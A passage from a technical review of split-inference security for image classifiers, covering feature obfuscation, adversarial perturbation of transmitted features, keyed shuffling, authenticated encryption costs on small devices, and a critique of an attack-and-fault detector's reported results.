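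In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning*, Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025) tried to hide one attribute of a face while preserving another. The server had to detect lipstick, and the adversary wanted to know whether the person wore a hat. They used heatmaps to find the regions of an image that mattered to the adversary's model but not to the server's, and blacked out or blurred them. They then trained an autoencoder on the device to turn the original features into those of the altered image.

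The method worked best after the eighth bottleneck block of ResNet-50, where the adversary's accuracy fell from 73% to 50%, which is chance level, while the server's rose from 84% to 85%. After the fourth block, the adversary's accuracy fell from 71% to 53% and the server's from 84% to 75%. After the twelfth, the adversary's fell from 72% to 65% and the server's from 85% to 77%. The test set had only 200 images, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. With VGG16, one version of the method hardly affected either model, and the most aggressive version lowered both to chance accuracy.

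The same paper reports that the quality of reconstructions from the fourth convolution layer of VGG16, measured by a multi-scale version of SSIM, fell from 0.80 to 0.18. That result comes from a single image, and the accuracy figures for VGG16 come from a different autoencoder, so together they do not show how much accuracy is lost at that level of privacy. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that a strong adversary could retrain on the protected features.

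### Hidden features can still be altered

There seems to be no published experiment that attacks a split network's predictions by perturbing its features and compares the results with and without obfuscation. The privacy results do not establish integrity, because the reconstruction and attribute tests above all involve passive attackers. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025), a survey of attacks on split learning, distinguishes passive attackers, who only observe, from active ones, who interfere.

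Even perfect secrecy would not be enough. Suppose the device and server share a new secret random tensor $r$ for each request. The device sends $h+r$, with arithmetic that wraps around so that the sum reveals nothing about $h$, and the server subtracts $r$. If an attacker adds $\delta$ on the way, the server computes

$$f\big((h+r+\delta)-r\big)=f(h+\delta).$$

The attacker has perturbed the features as intended without learning anything about them. In the toy example, the best perturbation depends only on the tail's weights and the correct class, so an attacker who knows both can lower the margin by $3.5\varepsilon$ without seeing $h$. For a deep tail, the attacker would need a perturbation that works across many inputs.

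Noise like Shredder's is even less of an obstacle to an attacker on the link. As with smoothing noise added on the device, the attacker sees the tensor after the noise has been added. An attacker who also has the tail's parameters can run PGD on that tensor as usual, without separating the noise from the features.

Privacy training does not directly address the perturbation either. NoPeek penalises what the features reveal about the input, but an attack's success depends on how much a change in those features alters the tail's output. Retraining could raise or lower that sensitivity, and only a test on the trained network would show which.

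Projection could help if the server applied it, keeping only the part of the received tensor that lies along the chosen principal components. For a linear tail with weights $w$, this replaces $w$ with a vector of equal or smaller length, so it cannot make an $l_2$ attack stronger. In the experiments by Higgins and colleagues, five components after the twelfth block were enough for the server to match its normal accuracy, so such a filter could remove most random noise. An attacker who knows the components can still place the whole perturbation along them. If only the device projects the features, an attacker on the link can use every direction. The server must therefore filter the features after receiving them, unlike obfuscation for privacy from the server, which the device must apply before sending.

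### Shuffling under a secret key

If token shuffling is used, an attacker who knows the tail $f$ can still compute the gradient directly from the intercepted tensor. When the tail's output does not depend on token order, $f(Ph)=f(h)$ for features $h$ and a permutation $P$ of their tokens, so the gradient at $Ph$ is the gradient at $h$ with its tokens reordered by $P$. Shuffling might disrupt a fixed perturbation prepared in advance, because its parts would land on different tokens each time.

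A keyed shuffle that the server has to undo is more promising. In the toy example, the attacker uses $\delta=(-\varepsilon,+\varepsilon,-\varepsilon)$. Suppose the device sends the second feature first, then the third, then the first. After the server restores the order, the attacker's changes have reached the wrong features, and the margin is

$$2(0.4-\varepsilon)-(0.5-\varepsilon)+0.5(0.2+\varepsilon)=0.4-0.5\varepsilon .$$

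The class now flips only when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.8, seven times the original threshold of 0.114. With thousands of features, most wrong orders would make the changes cancel almost as completely as random noise does.

The attacker can choose a perturbation that works regardless of feature order. Lowering all three features by $\varepsilon$ reduces the margin by $1.5\varepsilon$, so the class flips when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.267, however the features are shuffled. In a large tensor with equal numbers of positive and negative weights, the effect of such a uniform shift would mostly cancel out, but an attacker can test shifts in advance on a copy of the tail. Changing the scale factor in the BottleFit payload also affects every feature equally, regardless of order.

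An attacker may also be able to recover a fixed key without trying every channel order. Twelve channels have 479,001,600 possible orders, too many to test one by one on the live server. An attacker with a copy of the head can instead measure each channel's usual mean and spread and match these to the intercepted channels. If all devices share the key, the owner of one device can run a known image through the head, compare the result with the transmitted tensor, and work out the order. Using a new key for each request prevents both attacks, provided the tensor itself does not reveal the order.

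Shuffling can also leak information about the model. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes an attack on a cryptographic system that reveals shuffled activations for part of its computation. An attacker can recover the model's weights by aligning these activations. Adding noise makes alignment harder, but it is only a partial defense because too much noise lowers accuracy.

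### Averaging over noise and bypassing keys

An attacker at the device's input has to choose a perturbation before the device adds its noise. The usual response is expectation over transformation (EoT), which Athalye and colleagues used against randomised defences. The attacker draws $m$ possible noise tensors $n_j$ and follows the average gradient:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)+n_j),y\big).$$

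This favours perturbations that work for most draws. Shredder's noise should be especially easy to average over, because sorting thousands of sampled values and placing them in a stored order gives nearly the same tensor each time. For 9,408 features, two draws from the same stored distribution would typically differ by less than 5% of their length. An attacker who has obtained the 20 distributions and orders from a device so needs little more than one draw from each.

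Secret-key defences have a longer record of adaptive tests, though on images instead of transmitted features. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) shuffles the pixels within each block of an image. A block of $n$ pixels has $n!$ possible keys. The adaptive attacker guesses a key, shuffles the image with it, runs PGD, and reverses the shuffle. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) adds attacks that average over 30 keys and attacks crafted on substitute models trained with the attacker's own key, and reports that the defence remained robust.

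These attackers all work with specific keys, but guessing one turns out to be unnecessary. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, consider an attacker who has the classifier's parameters and training data but not the key. The attacker puts a new trainable function $q_\psi$ in place of the secret transform and keeps the classifier $f$ frozen:

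$$\psi^*=\arg\min_\psi\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f(q_\psi(x)),y\big)\Big].$$

The function only has to produce output that the classifier labels correctly, even if that output differs from the secret transform's. The attacker then runs PGD through $q_{\psi^*}$ and $f$ and submits the resulting image to the real system. This method, called parametric bypass approximation, defeated an earlier keyed defence based on block-wise pixel shuffling, apparently the one that had withstood attacks using the guessed keys and substitute models.

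Rusu and colleagues' own defence did better. It trains a small network to reproduce each image from its pixel coordinates, starting from secret random weights, and passes that network's internal activations to the classifier. The bypass attack found more successful perturbations than the other attacks they tried, but the defence still hindered it on CIFAR-10. They do not claim that their classifier is robust. The method would also require a lot of computation on a small device, which would have to train a network for every image.

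If the device in a split system applied this secret transform and sent the activations, an on-path attacker could perturb them using only the gradient of the known classifier, because the key hides only the earlier step from pixels to activations. To obstruct this attacker, the server has to apply a secret step after receiving the activations.

The bypass might work there too. An attacker with the tail's parameters could put a trainable layer in front of a copy of the tail and train it on intercepted tensors, using the server's replies as labels. A layer with 144 weights could represent the correct order for a fixed shuffle of BottleFit's 12 channels. If the shuffle changed with each request, there would be no single order to learn. No one seems to have tried either version on a split network.

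### Noise inside the server

A server can also add noise after the features arrive, without the many passes that certified smoothing requires. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) adds noise to each query, and *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) adds it to the network's hidden layers. The noise is meant to mislead attackers who find a perturbation by observing how the output changes. These are the closest tests of obfuscation as a defence against misclassification, although neither involves a link between device and server.

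The noise makes it hard for an attacker to choose the next step from a single answer. Averaging $m$ answers reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt m$. If a small change shifts the score by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the attacker needs to average about 800 answers before the change and 800 after it for the shift to be twice the standard deviation of the noise left in the difference. Needing that many queries could be a serious obstacle for a device owner with a limited number of them. An on-path attacker can rarely query the server that often.

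Randomisation would also usually fail to stop a perturbation found by other means, such as one computed from leaked parameters or a good surrogate. The 2023 paper assumes that the randomised network's average output equals the original network's, so by the paper's definition any adversarial example for the original network is also one for the randomised network.

### Surrogates built from obfuscated features

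The effect on surrogates is harder to predict. Intercepted features greatly strengthened the surrogates that Rossolini, Brau and colleagues trained, but there seems to be no repeat of their experiment with obfuscation. Random noise should mainly slow the training. If a surrogate's head $\hat g$ learns by minimising the squared distance to $g(x)+n$, where the noise $n$ is independent of the input and has mean $\bar n$, then

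$$\mathbb E_n\|\hat g(x)-g(x)-n\|_2^2=\|\hat g(x)-g(x)-\bar n\|_2^2+\text{constant}.$$

With enough data, the surrogate learns the original features plus a fixed offset, which its later layers can correct for. A fixed channel order is equally easy to handle, since the surrogate can learn the channels in whatever order they arrive. If the order changes with every request, the attacker has to restore it first, as *Position Matters* did for tokens.

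Removing information from the features might help more, since the surrogate would have less to copy. But features that reveal less of the input are not necessarily worse for training a surrogate. In the tests by Rossolini, Brau and colleagues, features from later blocks usually produced better surrogates, even though images are harder to reconstruct from them. A defence could therefore lower SSIM and still leave the attacker with the information that matters for classification.

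### Attacks that need neither the key nor the link

If the size of the change is unlimited, an attacker can make the server give a wrong answer under any shuffle by sending random values. Replaying a recorded tensor also works if the key is fixed, because the tensor remains valid. If the key changes with each request, the server would restore the old tensor in the wrong order. The attacker could then no longer choose the class, but the answer would probably still be wrong.

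A keyed shuffle also has no effect on an attacker at the camera, because the server undoes it:

$$f\big(P^{-1}P\,g(x+\delta)\big)=f\big(g(x+\delta)\big).$$

The universal patterns that Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues computed from the head alone would therefore work just as well on a system with keyed shuffling.

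## Checking the features when they arrive

The server can check the tensor it receives before running its layers on it, which none of the defences so far do. A cryptographic check shows whether the features are exactly the ones the device sent. A statistical check looks for features that differ from what the device normally sends, whoever changed them.

### Authenticated encryption

Authenticated encryption hides a message and lets the receiver detect any change to it. The device and the server share a secret key $K$. For each tensor $h$, the device computes

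$$(C,\,t)=\mathrm{Enc}_K(N,\,A,\,h).$$

Here $C$ is the encrypted tensor and $t$ is the tag, usually 16 bytes long. $N$ is a number that never repeats under the same key. $A$ is data, such as the split point, that the device sends unencrypted but the tag also covers. The server recomputes the tag from the key and everything it received, and discards the message if the result differs from $t$.

*Comparative Performance Analysis of Lightweight Cryptographic Algorithms on Resource-Constrained IoT Platforms* (Sorescu, Chiriac and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Ascon, a cipher for small devices. Ascon mixes $N$, $A$ and the encrypted data into a 320-bit internal state and derives the tag from the final state, so changing any bit gives a different tag. An attacker without the key has to guess the tag, with one chance in $2^{128}$ per attempt. An ordinary checksum doesn't provide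 this protection, because anyone can recompute it.

Encryption without an authentication tag would not stop the attacks on the features. A stream cipher combines each bit of the message with a secret bit, so an attacker who flips a bit of the encrypted tensor flips the same bit in the server's decrypted copy. In the BottleFit format, flipping the top bit of an encrypted byte moves that feature by 128 of its 256 levels. Flipping the lowest exponent bit of the scale factor doubles or halves every feature. The attacker only needs to know where each value is in the message.

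A recorded message still has a valid tag, so the tag alone does not stop replay. TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, also uses a counter. Both sides count the messages, and the count determines $N$, so an old message fails the check at the server's current count. In DTLS, the version for links that can lose or reorder messages, each message carries its number, and the server can drop any message whose number it has already accepted. Replaying a recorded tensor would have matched the VAE attack on CIFAR-100 at full strength, but these checks prevent it. TLS protects the server's reply in the same way, so the attacker cannot forge that either.

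TLS 1.3 lets a returning device send data in its first message, before the server has replied. Restuccia, Tschofenig and Baccelli (2020), in *Low-Power IoT Communication Security*, point out that TLS cannot protect this early data against replay, so the application has to. A battery-powered camera that wakes up, sends one tensor and goes back to sleep is the kind of device that would send early data. An attacker can also hold back a valid message and deliver it late. If the server acts on predictions as they arrive, the device should put the time of capture inside the protected message.

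The 16-byte tag adds only 0.17% to the 9,408 one-byte features of the BottleFit example, or 3.4 ms to a two-second transmission over LoRa.

With one tag for the whole tensor, the server cannot verify any features until every packet has arrived, so it can no longer tolerate missing packets, as Okada and Nishio trained for. The device can instead tag each packet separately. With 200 bytes of features per packet, the tags add 8%. But an on-path attacker can then block chosen packets. In the toy example, if the server sets missing features to zero, blocking the first feature changes the margin from 0.4 to $-0.4$ and flips the class. The server can detect that a packet is missing but cannot distinguish an attack from a poor connection.

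### What encryption costs a small device

Yousefi and colleagues justify their unencrypted link by arguing that small devices lack the energy and computing power for effective encryption, and that encrypting would delay a time-sensitive process. They give no measurements, and other researchers' measurements suggest the argument is mostly wrong for devices that can run part of an image classifier.

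TLS needs the most computation during the handshake at the start of a connection, when the two sides agree on a key and authenticate each other with public-key cryptography or an existing shared secret. After that they use symmetric encryption, which needs much less, as Restuccia and colleagues explain.

In *Testing TLS 1.3 PQC on constrained devices and microcontrollers*, Gillot, Buchanan and Turino (2026) timed complete TLS 1.3 handshakes over home Wi-Fi on three microcontroller boards and a small Linux computer. The table shows one conventional combination of algorithms and one designed to resist quantum computers. The energy values are converted from the paper's figures for handshakes per joule, which exclude the device's idle energy use.

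| Device | Clock speed | Conventional (X25519, RSA) | Quantum-resistant (ML-KEM-512, ML-DSA-44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pico W | 125 MHz | 334 ms, 9.8 mJ | 197 ms, 7.0 mJ |
| Pico 2 W | 150 MHz | 65 ms, 2.8 mJ | 93 ms, 4.9 mJ |
| ESP32 | 240 MHz | 874 ms, 54 mJ | 115 ms, 18 mJ |
| Raspberry Pi Zero | 1 GHz | 18 ms, 4.1 mJ | 20 ms, 3.8 mJ |

The slowest result is due more to the software than to the hardware. The encryption library has no optimised X25519 code for the ESP32's processor, and the same board finished in 122 ms with P-256, another common key exchange.

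A deployed split system would need somewhat more authentication than the benchmark measures. Gillot and colleagues had the device verify the server's signature but not whether a trusted authority had issued the certificate. Without that second check, an on-path attacker could present their own certificate. The server must also verify the device, or an attacker could block the device and connect in its place. A secret key installed on both sides in advance can let each verify the other, and Restuccia and colleagues note that the simplest version needs no public-key cryptography.

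After the handshake, the time and energy needed depend on how much data the device sends. Sorescu and colleagues tested several ciphers on a Bluetooth sensor board. In a bulk transfer, Ascon reached more than 16 KB/s and used less than 0.75 µJ per byte. At those rates, the BottleFit payload takes less than 0.6 s and about 7 mJ. These figures include the Bluetooth transmission, so they are upper limits on the time and energy the cipher itself uses.

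The same board has a coprocessor for AES, the most widely used cipher. Sorescu and colleagues put its speed at over 1 MB/s and its power at 3–5 mW, though they did not test it. The coprocessor would encrypt the payload in under 10 ms for less than 0.05 mJ, and also using AES to compute the tag would roughly double both figures. The split networks that Yousefi and colleagues attacked have no added bottleneck and send far more data. A tensor of 100,352 features at 32 bits each fills 401 KB, which the coprocessor would take about 0.4 s to encrypt. Sending it at 16 KB/s would take 25 s, so encryption would add little to the delay.

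Running the head also takes much more computation than encrypting its output. The first layer of a standard ResNet takes about 118 million multiplications per photograph. Even a slow software cipher, at 200 cycles per byte, would encrypt the BottleFit payload in 1.9 million cycles.

Encryption takes more energy per photograph when a device sends one photograph an hour and makes a new connection each time. A 9.8 mJ handshake would then use more energy than encrypting and sending the features, though this comparison is rough because the two figures come from different boards. DTLS 1.3 can avoid most of these handshakes by giving each connection an identifier, which lets a device sleep for a long time and then continue the same secure connection even if its network address has changed.

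Memory can be a harder limit than time or energy. Restuccia and colleagues found that the security code made up as much as half of a simple device's firmware and, in some configurations, accounted for a fifth of the firmware's working memory. The Pico W, with 264 KB of memory, failed on the larger quantum-resistant signatures. But a board this small could hardly run an image classifier's first layers either, because the output of ResNet's first layer takes up 803 KB even at one byte per value.

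The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) looked for new algorithms for very small devices on which its existing standards did not perform acceptably, according to its *Lightweight Cryptography* page. In August 2025 it published a standard based on Ascon, which provides authenticated encryption with a compact internal state. Operators whose devices have no AES hardware therefore have a standard alternative.

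Yousefi and colleagues also write that devices often send features over wireless links without encryption, but offer no survey of device traffic to support this. The attacks on split networks described so far were all laboratory experiments, so they do not show how often anyone tampers with features in practice.

### What authentication leaves open

A valid authentication tag shows that the tensor came from a holder of the key and was not changed in transit. An attacker who alters the picture at the camera needs neither the key nor access to the connection, because the device itself attaches a valid tag to the features it computes from that picture.

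Protected hardware can stop malware on the device from copying the key, but the malware can still submit an altered tensor to that hardware and receive a valid tag. An attacker with physical access may be able to extract the key. Gillot and colleagues cite an attack on their encryption library that broke its Ed25519 signatures using 4,000 recordings of power consumption. If the device identifies itself with such a signature, the attacker can then impersonate it from anywhere.

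Authentication gives no protection against a malicious server, which has the key. Even with an honest server, it protects the features only until they are decrypted. If a gateway decrypts the traffic and passes it on, an attacker between the gateway and the process that runs the tail can alter the features. The operator can close this gap by having the device authenticate each tensor directly to that process.

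Ordinary tags do not work with analogue transmission, because the receiver's noise changes every value slightly and the check would fail on every tensor, attacked or not. To use a tag, the operator has to quantise the features and send them digitally.

### Sorting features into clean, faulty and attacked

A statistical check might catch some attacks that authentication misses, because the server examines the features themselves. In *AI-Based Detection and Classification of Adversarial and Fault-Induced Threats in Split Computing* (2026), Esposito, Magliano and colleagues trained a small network to classify incoming features as clean, corrupted by a hardware fault in the device, or produced by an attack. Separating faults from attacks matters because a fault calls for a self-test or a repair, while an attack calls for rejecting the input. Their preliminary study, *AI-Based Classification of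 Adversarial Attacks vs. Hardware Fault Corruptions* (2025), distinguished attacks from faults with 93.91% accuracy but had no class for clean features.

The split network was a ResNet-50 with a bottleneck of 1 to 12 channels. Esposito and colleagues took 2,500 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 50 classes, and recorded the features in three conditions. They ran the head normally for the clean class. They flipped bits in blocks of a layer's output for the fault class, corrupting 0.4% to 10% of the values. They perturbed the photographs for the attack class. They then balanced the three classes at about 2,500 samples each and used 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

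The classifier has two hidden layers and runs on the server in parallel with the tail. For comparison, Esposito and colleagues adapted an older attack detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the clean features and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. This distance gives more weight to a deviation in a direction in which clean features rarely vary. The table shows the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are right) and recall (the share of cases detected), and the extra operations relative to ordinary split inference:

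| Channels | New classifier: F1 | New classifier: extra operations | Mahalanobis: F1 | Mahalanobis: extra operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.04% | 26.59% | 74.34% | 178.1% |
| 2 | 96.66% | 26.74% | 64.47% | 178.2% |
| 3 | 97.84% | 31.07% | 84.58% | 178.3% |
| 6 | 96.09% | 33.33% | 87.80% | 178.8% |
| 9 | 98.51% | 34.32% | 89.67% | 180.0% |
| 12 | 98.65% | 34.52% | 86.57% | 184.6% |

The new classifier is better at every width and needs far fewer operations. But it was trained on thousands of examples of the same attack and kinds of fault used in the test. The Mahalanobis distance mainly measures how far features lie from clean data, so it might work better against an unfamiliar attack, which the comparison does not include.

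A third method, a simple statistical test for faults, scored exactly 66.67% at three of the six widths. A detector that flags everything gets this score when two classes are equally common. The test was therefore probably useless at those widths, and its score probably comes from a two-class task, which would make it not comparable with scores for sorting features into three classes.

The new classifier's reported overhead of 34.52% is surprisingly high. If the feature maps measure 28 × 28, as in BottleFit, the twelve-channel version takes about 0.76 million multiplications. ResNet-50 takes about 4 billion, so the classifier should add around 0.02%. The only other step the paper mentions is normalisation, which takes little computation. Either the true overhead is much lower than reported or the count includes operations that the paper does not describe.

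### The attack behind the results

As in the preliminary study, the attacker has a copy of the head and perturbs only its input. Esposito and colleagues assume that the link is intact, so they do not test the detector on features altered in transit. A replayed tensor would be particularly hard to detect because it is a genuine output of the head, and the detector should classify it as clean about as often as any other clean tensor. The server needs sequence numbers to stop replay, however good its detector is.

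At each step, the attack computes the length of the feature tensor and changes the image in the direction that increases this length:

$$x\leftarrow x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\|g(x)\|\big).$$

It then queries the tail and stops as soon as the predicted class changes, or after 300 steps. The procedure limits each step but not the total change, so the altered photograph may not look normal.

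This attack is easy to detect because it is designed to make the features larger. With three channels, the attacked features had a standard deviation of 0.74, compared with 0.70 for clean ones, and a wider range. With nine channels, the largest attacked value was 20.17 and the largest clean value was 6.00. The classifier may have learned little more than to look for large values. Esposito and colleagues say the classifier missed some attacks because the attack makes its features as similar as possible to clean ones, but no part of the procedure does this.

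They tested no adaptive attack. The attacker has everything needed to build one, because the detector takes only the head's output and the attacker has the head. They can generate clean and attacked features, train their own copy $c$ of the detector, and search for a perturbation that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|-\lambda\,L\big(c(g(x+\delta)),\text{clean}\big).$$

The first term moves the features away from their original values, and the second penalises changes that the copied detector flags. The attacker could query the tail to see when the predicted class changes. Adaptive attacks of this kind defeated most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, so the reported detection rates are weak evidence of how well the detector would work against an attacker who knows it exists.

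With three channels, the faulty features had a standard deviation of 0.11, less than a sixth of the clean value, and were much closer to the average clean tensor than individual clean tensors were. It is also odd that corrupting up to a tenth of a layer's values would have this effect. The paper applies its preprocessing to the three datasets separately, which could have caused the small spread. If so, the classifier is partly recognising the preprocessing, which a server could not reproduce without already knowing the class. The two-channel version is some evidence against this explanation, because its faulty features had an almost normal spread (0.65, compared with 0.72) and the classifier still recognised 97.52% of them.

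The test also reuses photographs, each of which can appear in clean, faulty and attacked form. The paper does not state whether all versions of a photograph were kept together in either the training set or the test set. If they were split between the two, the scores are probably higher than they would be on new scenes.

The result for twelve channels contains an error, so the true detection rate is unclear. The paper reports that the classifier labelled 86.94% of attacked features as attacked, 4.02% as clean and 0.06% as faulty, which adds up to 91.02% instead of 100%. The first figure is the same as for one channel and the other two are the same as for nine channels, so this may be a copying mistake. If the figures for clean and faulty features are right, the F1 score of 98.65% would require a detection rate of about 99%.

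### How many alarms are real

Esposito and colleagues recommend three channels as the best compromise. With that version, the classifier detected 97.96% of attacks and wrongly labelled 4.42% of clean features as attacked. In the test, there were about as many attacks as clean inputs. In use, attacks would presumably be rare. If one input in 1,000 is an attack and there are no faults, the share of attack alarms that are real is

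$$\frac{0.9796\times0.001}{0.9796\times0.001+0.0442\times0.999}\approx 2.2\%.$$

In a million requests, the server would raise about 980 correct alarms and 44,200 false ones. An operator who rejected every flagged input would refuse 45 legitimate requests for each attack stopped. A camera sending ten frames a second would set off a false alarm about every 2.3 seconds.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real. The test set is too small to measure a rate that low. It has about 250 clean samples, so the measured rate of 4.42% is 11 false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%. Esposito and colleagues would need about 3,000 clean samples with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

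The server could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting. If errors on successive frames were independent, about one in 11,600 sets of three frames would produce three false alarms, and the server would still catch 94% of attacks that last three frames. But successive frames look alike, so an unusual scene would probably cause repeated false alarms. Waiting also would not help against an attack on a single photograph.

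Authentication makes the remaining alarms easier to interpret, because unusual features with a valid tag probably originate at the camera or in the device. The server could then request another photograph before it acts, which would do little harm if the alarm was false.

### Compression helps one defence and hinders the other

Wider bottlenecks help the detector because a small shift in each feature is easier to recognise across 12 channels than across one. An attacker gains from having more features to change for much the same reason. The false-alarm rate was 0.80% with 12 channels and 4.42% with three. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, about a tenth of the alarms with 12 channels would be real, whichever value of the uncertain detection rate is right. These rates are based on very few errors, since 0.80% is only two test images.

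On these figures, three channels look like a poor choice for a server that relies on the alarms. Going from three to twelve adds only 3.45 percentage points to the reported overhead and cuts false alarms by a factor of five. The bigger drawback is that the device has to send four times as much data.

Compression can, however, make attacks less likely to succeed, as Zhang and colleagues found when they compared ResNet152 with its twelve-channel version. An operator who widened the bottleneck to improve detection could lose some of this benefit. Widening it from three to twelve channels may avoid this trade-off, since the twelve-channel network was harder to attack than the three-channel one in most of Zhang and colleagues' tests. The trade-off would arise above twelve channels, where Esposito and colleagues did not test the detector. The two studies also used different networks and attacks,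 so they cannot show which width leaves the fewest successful attacks undetected.
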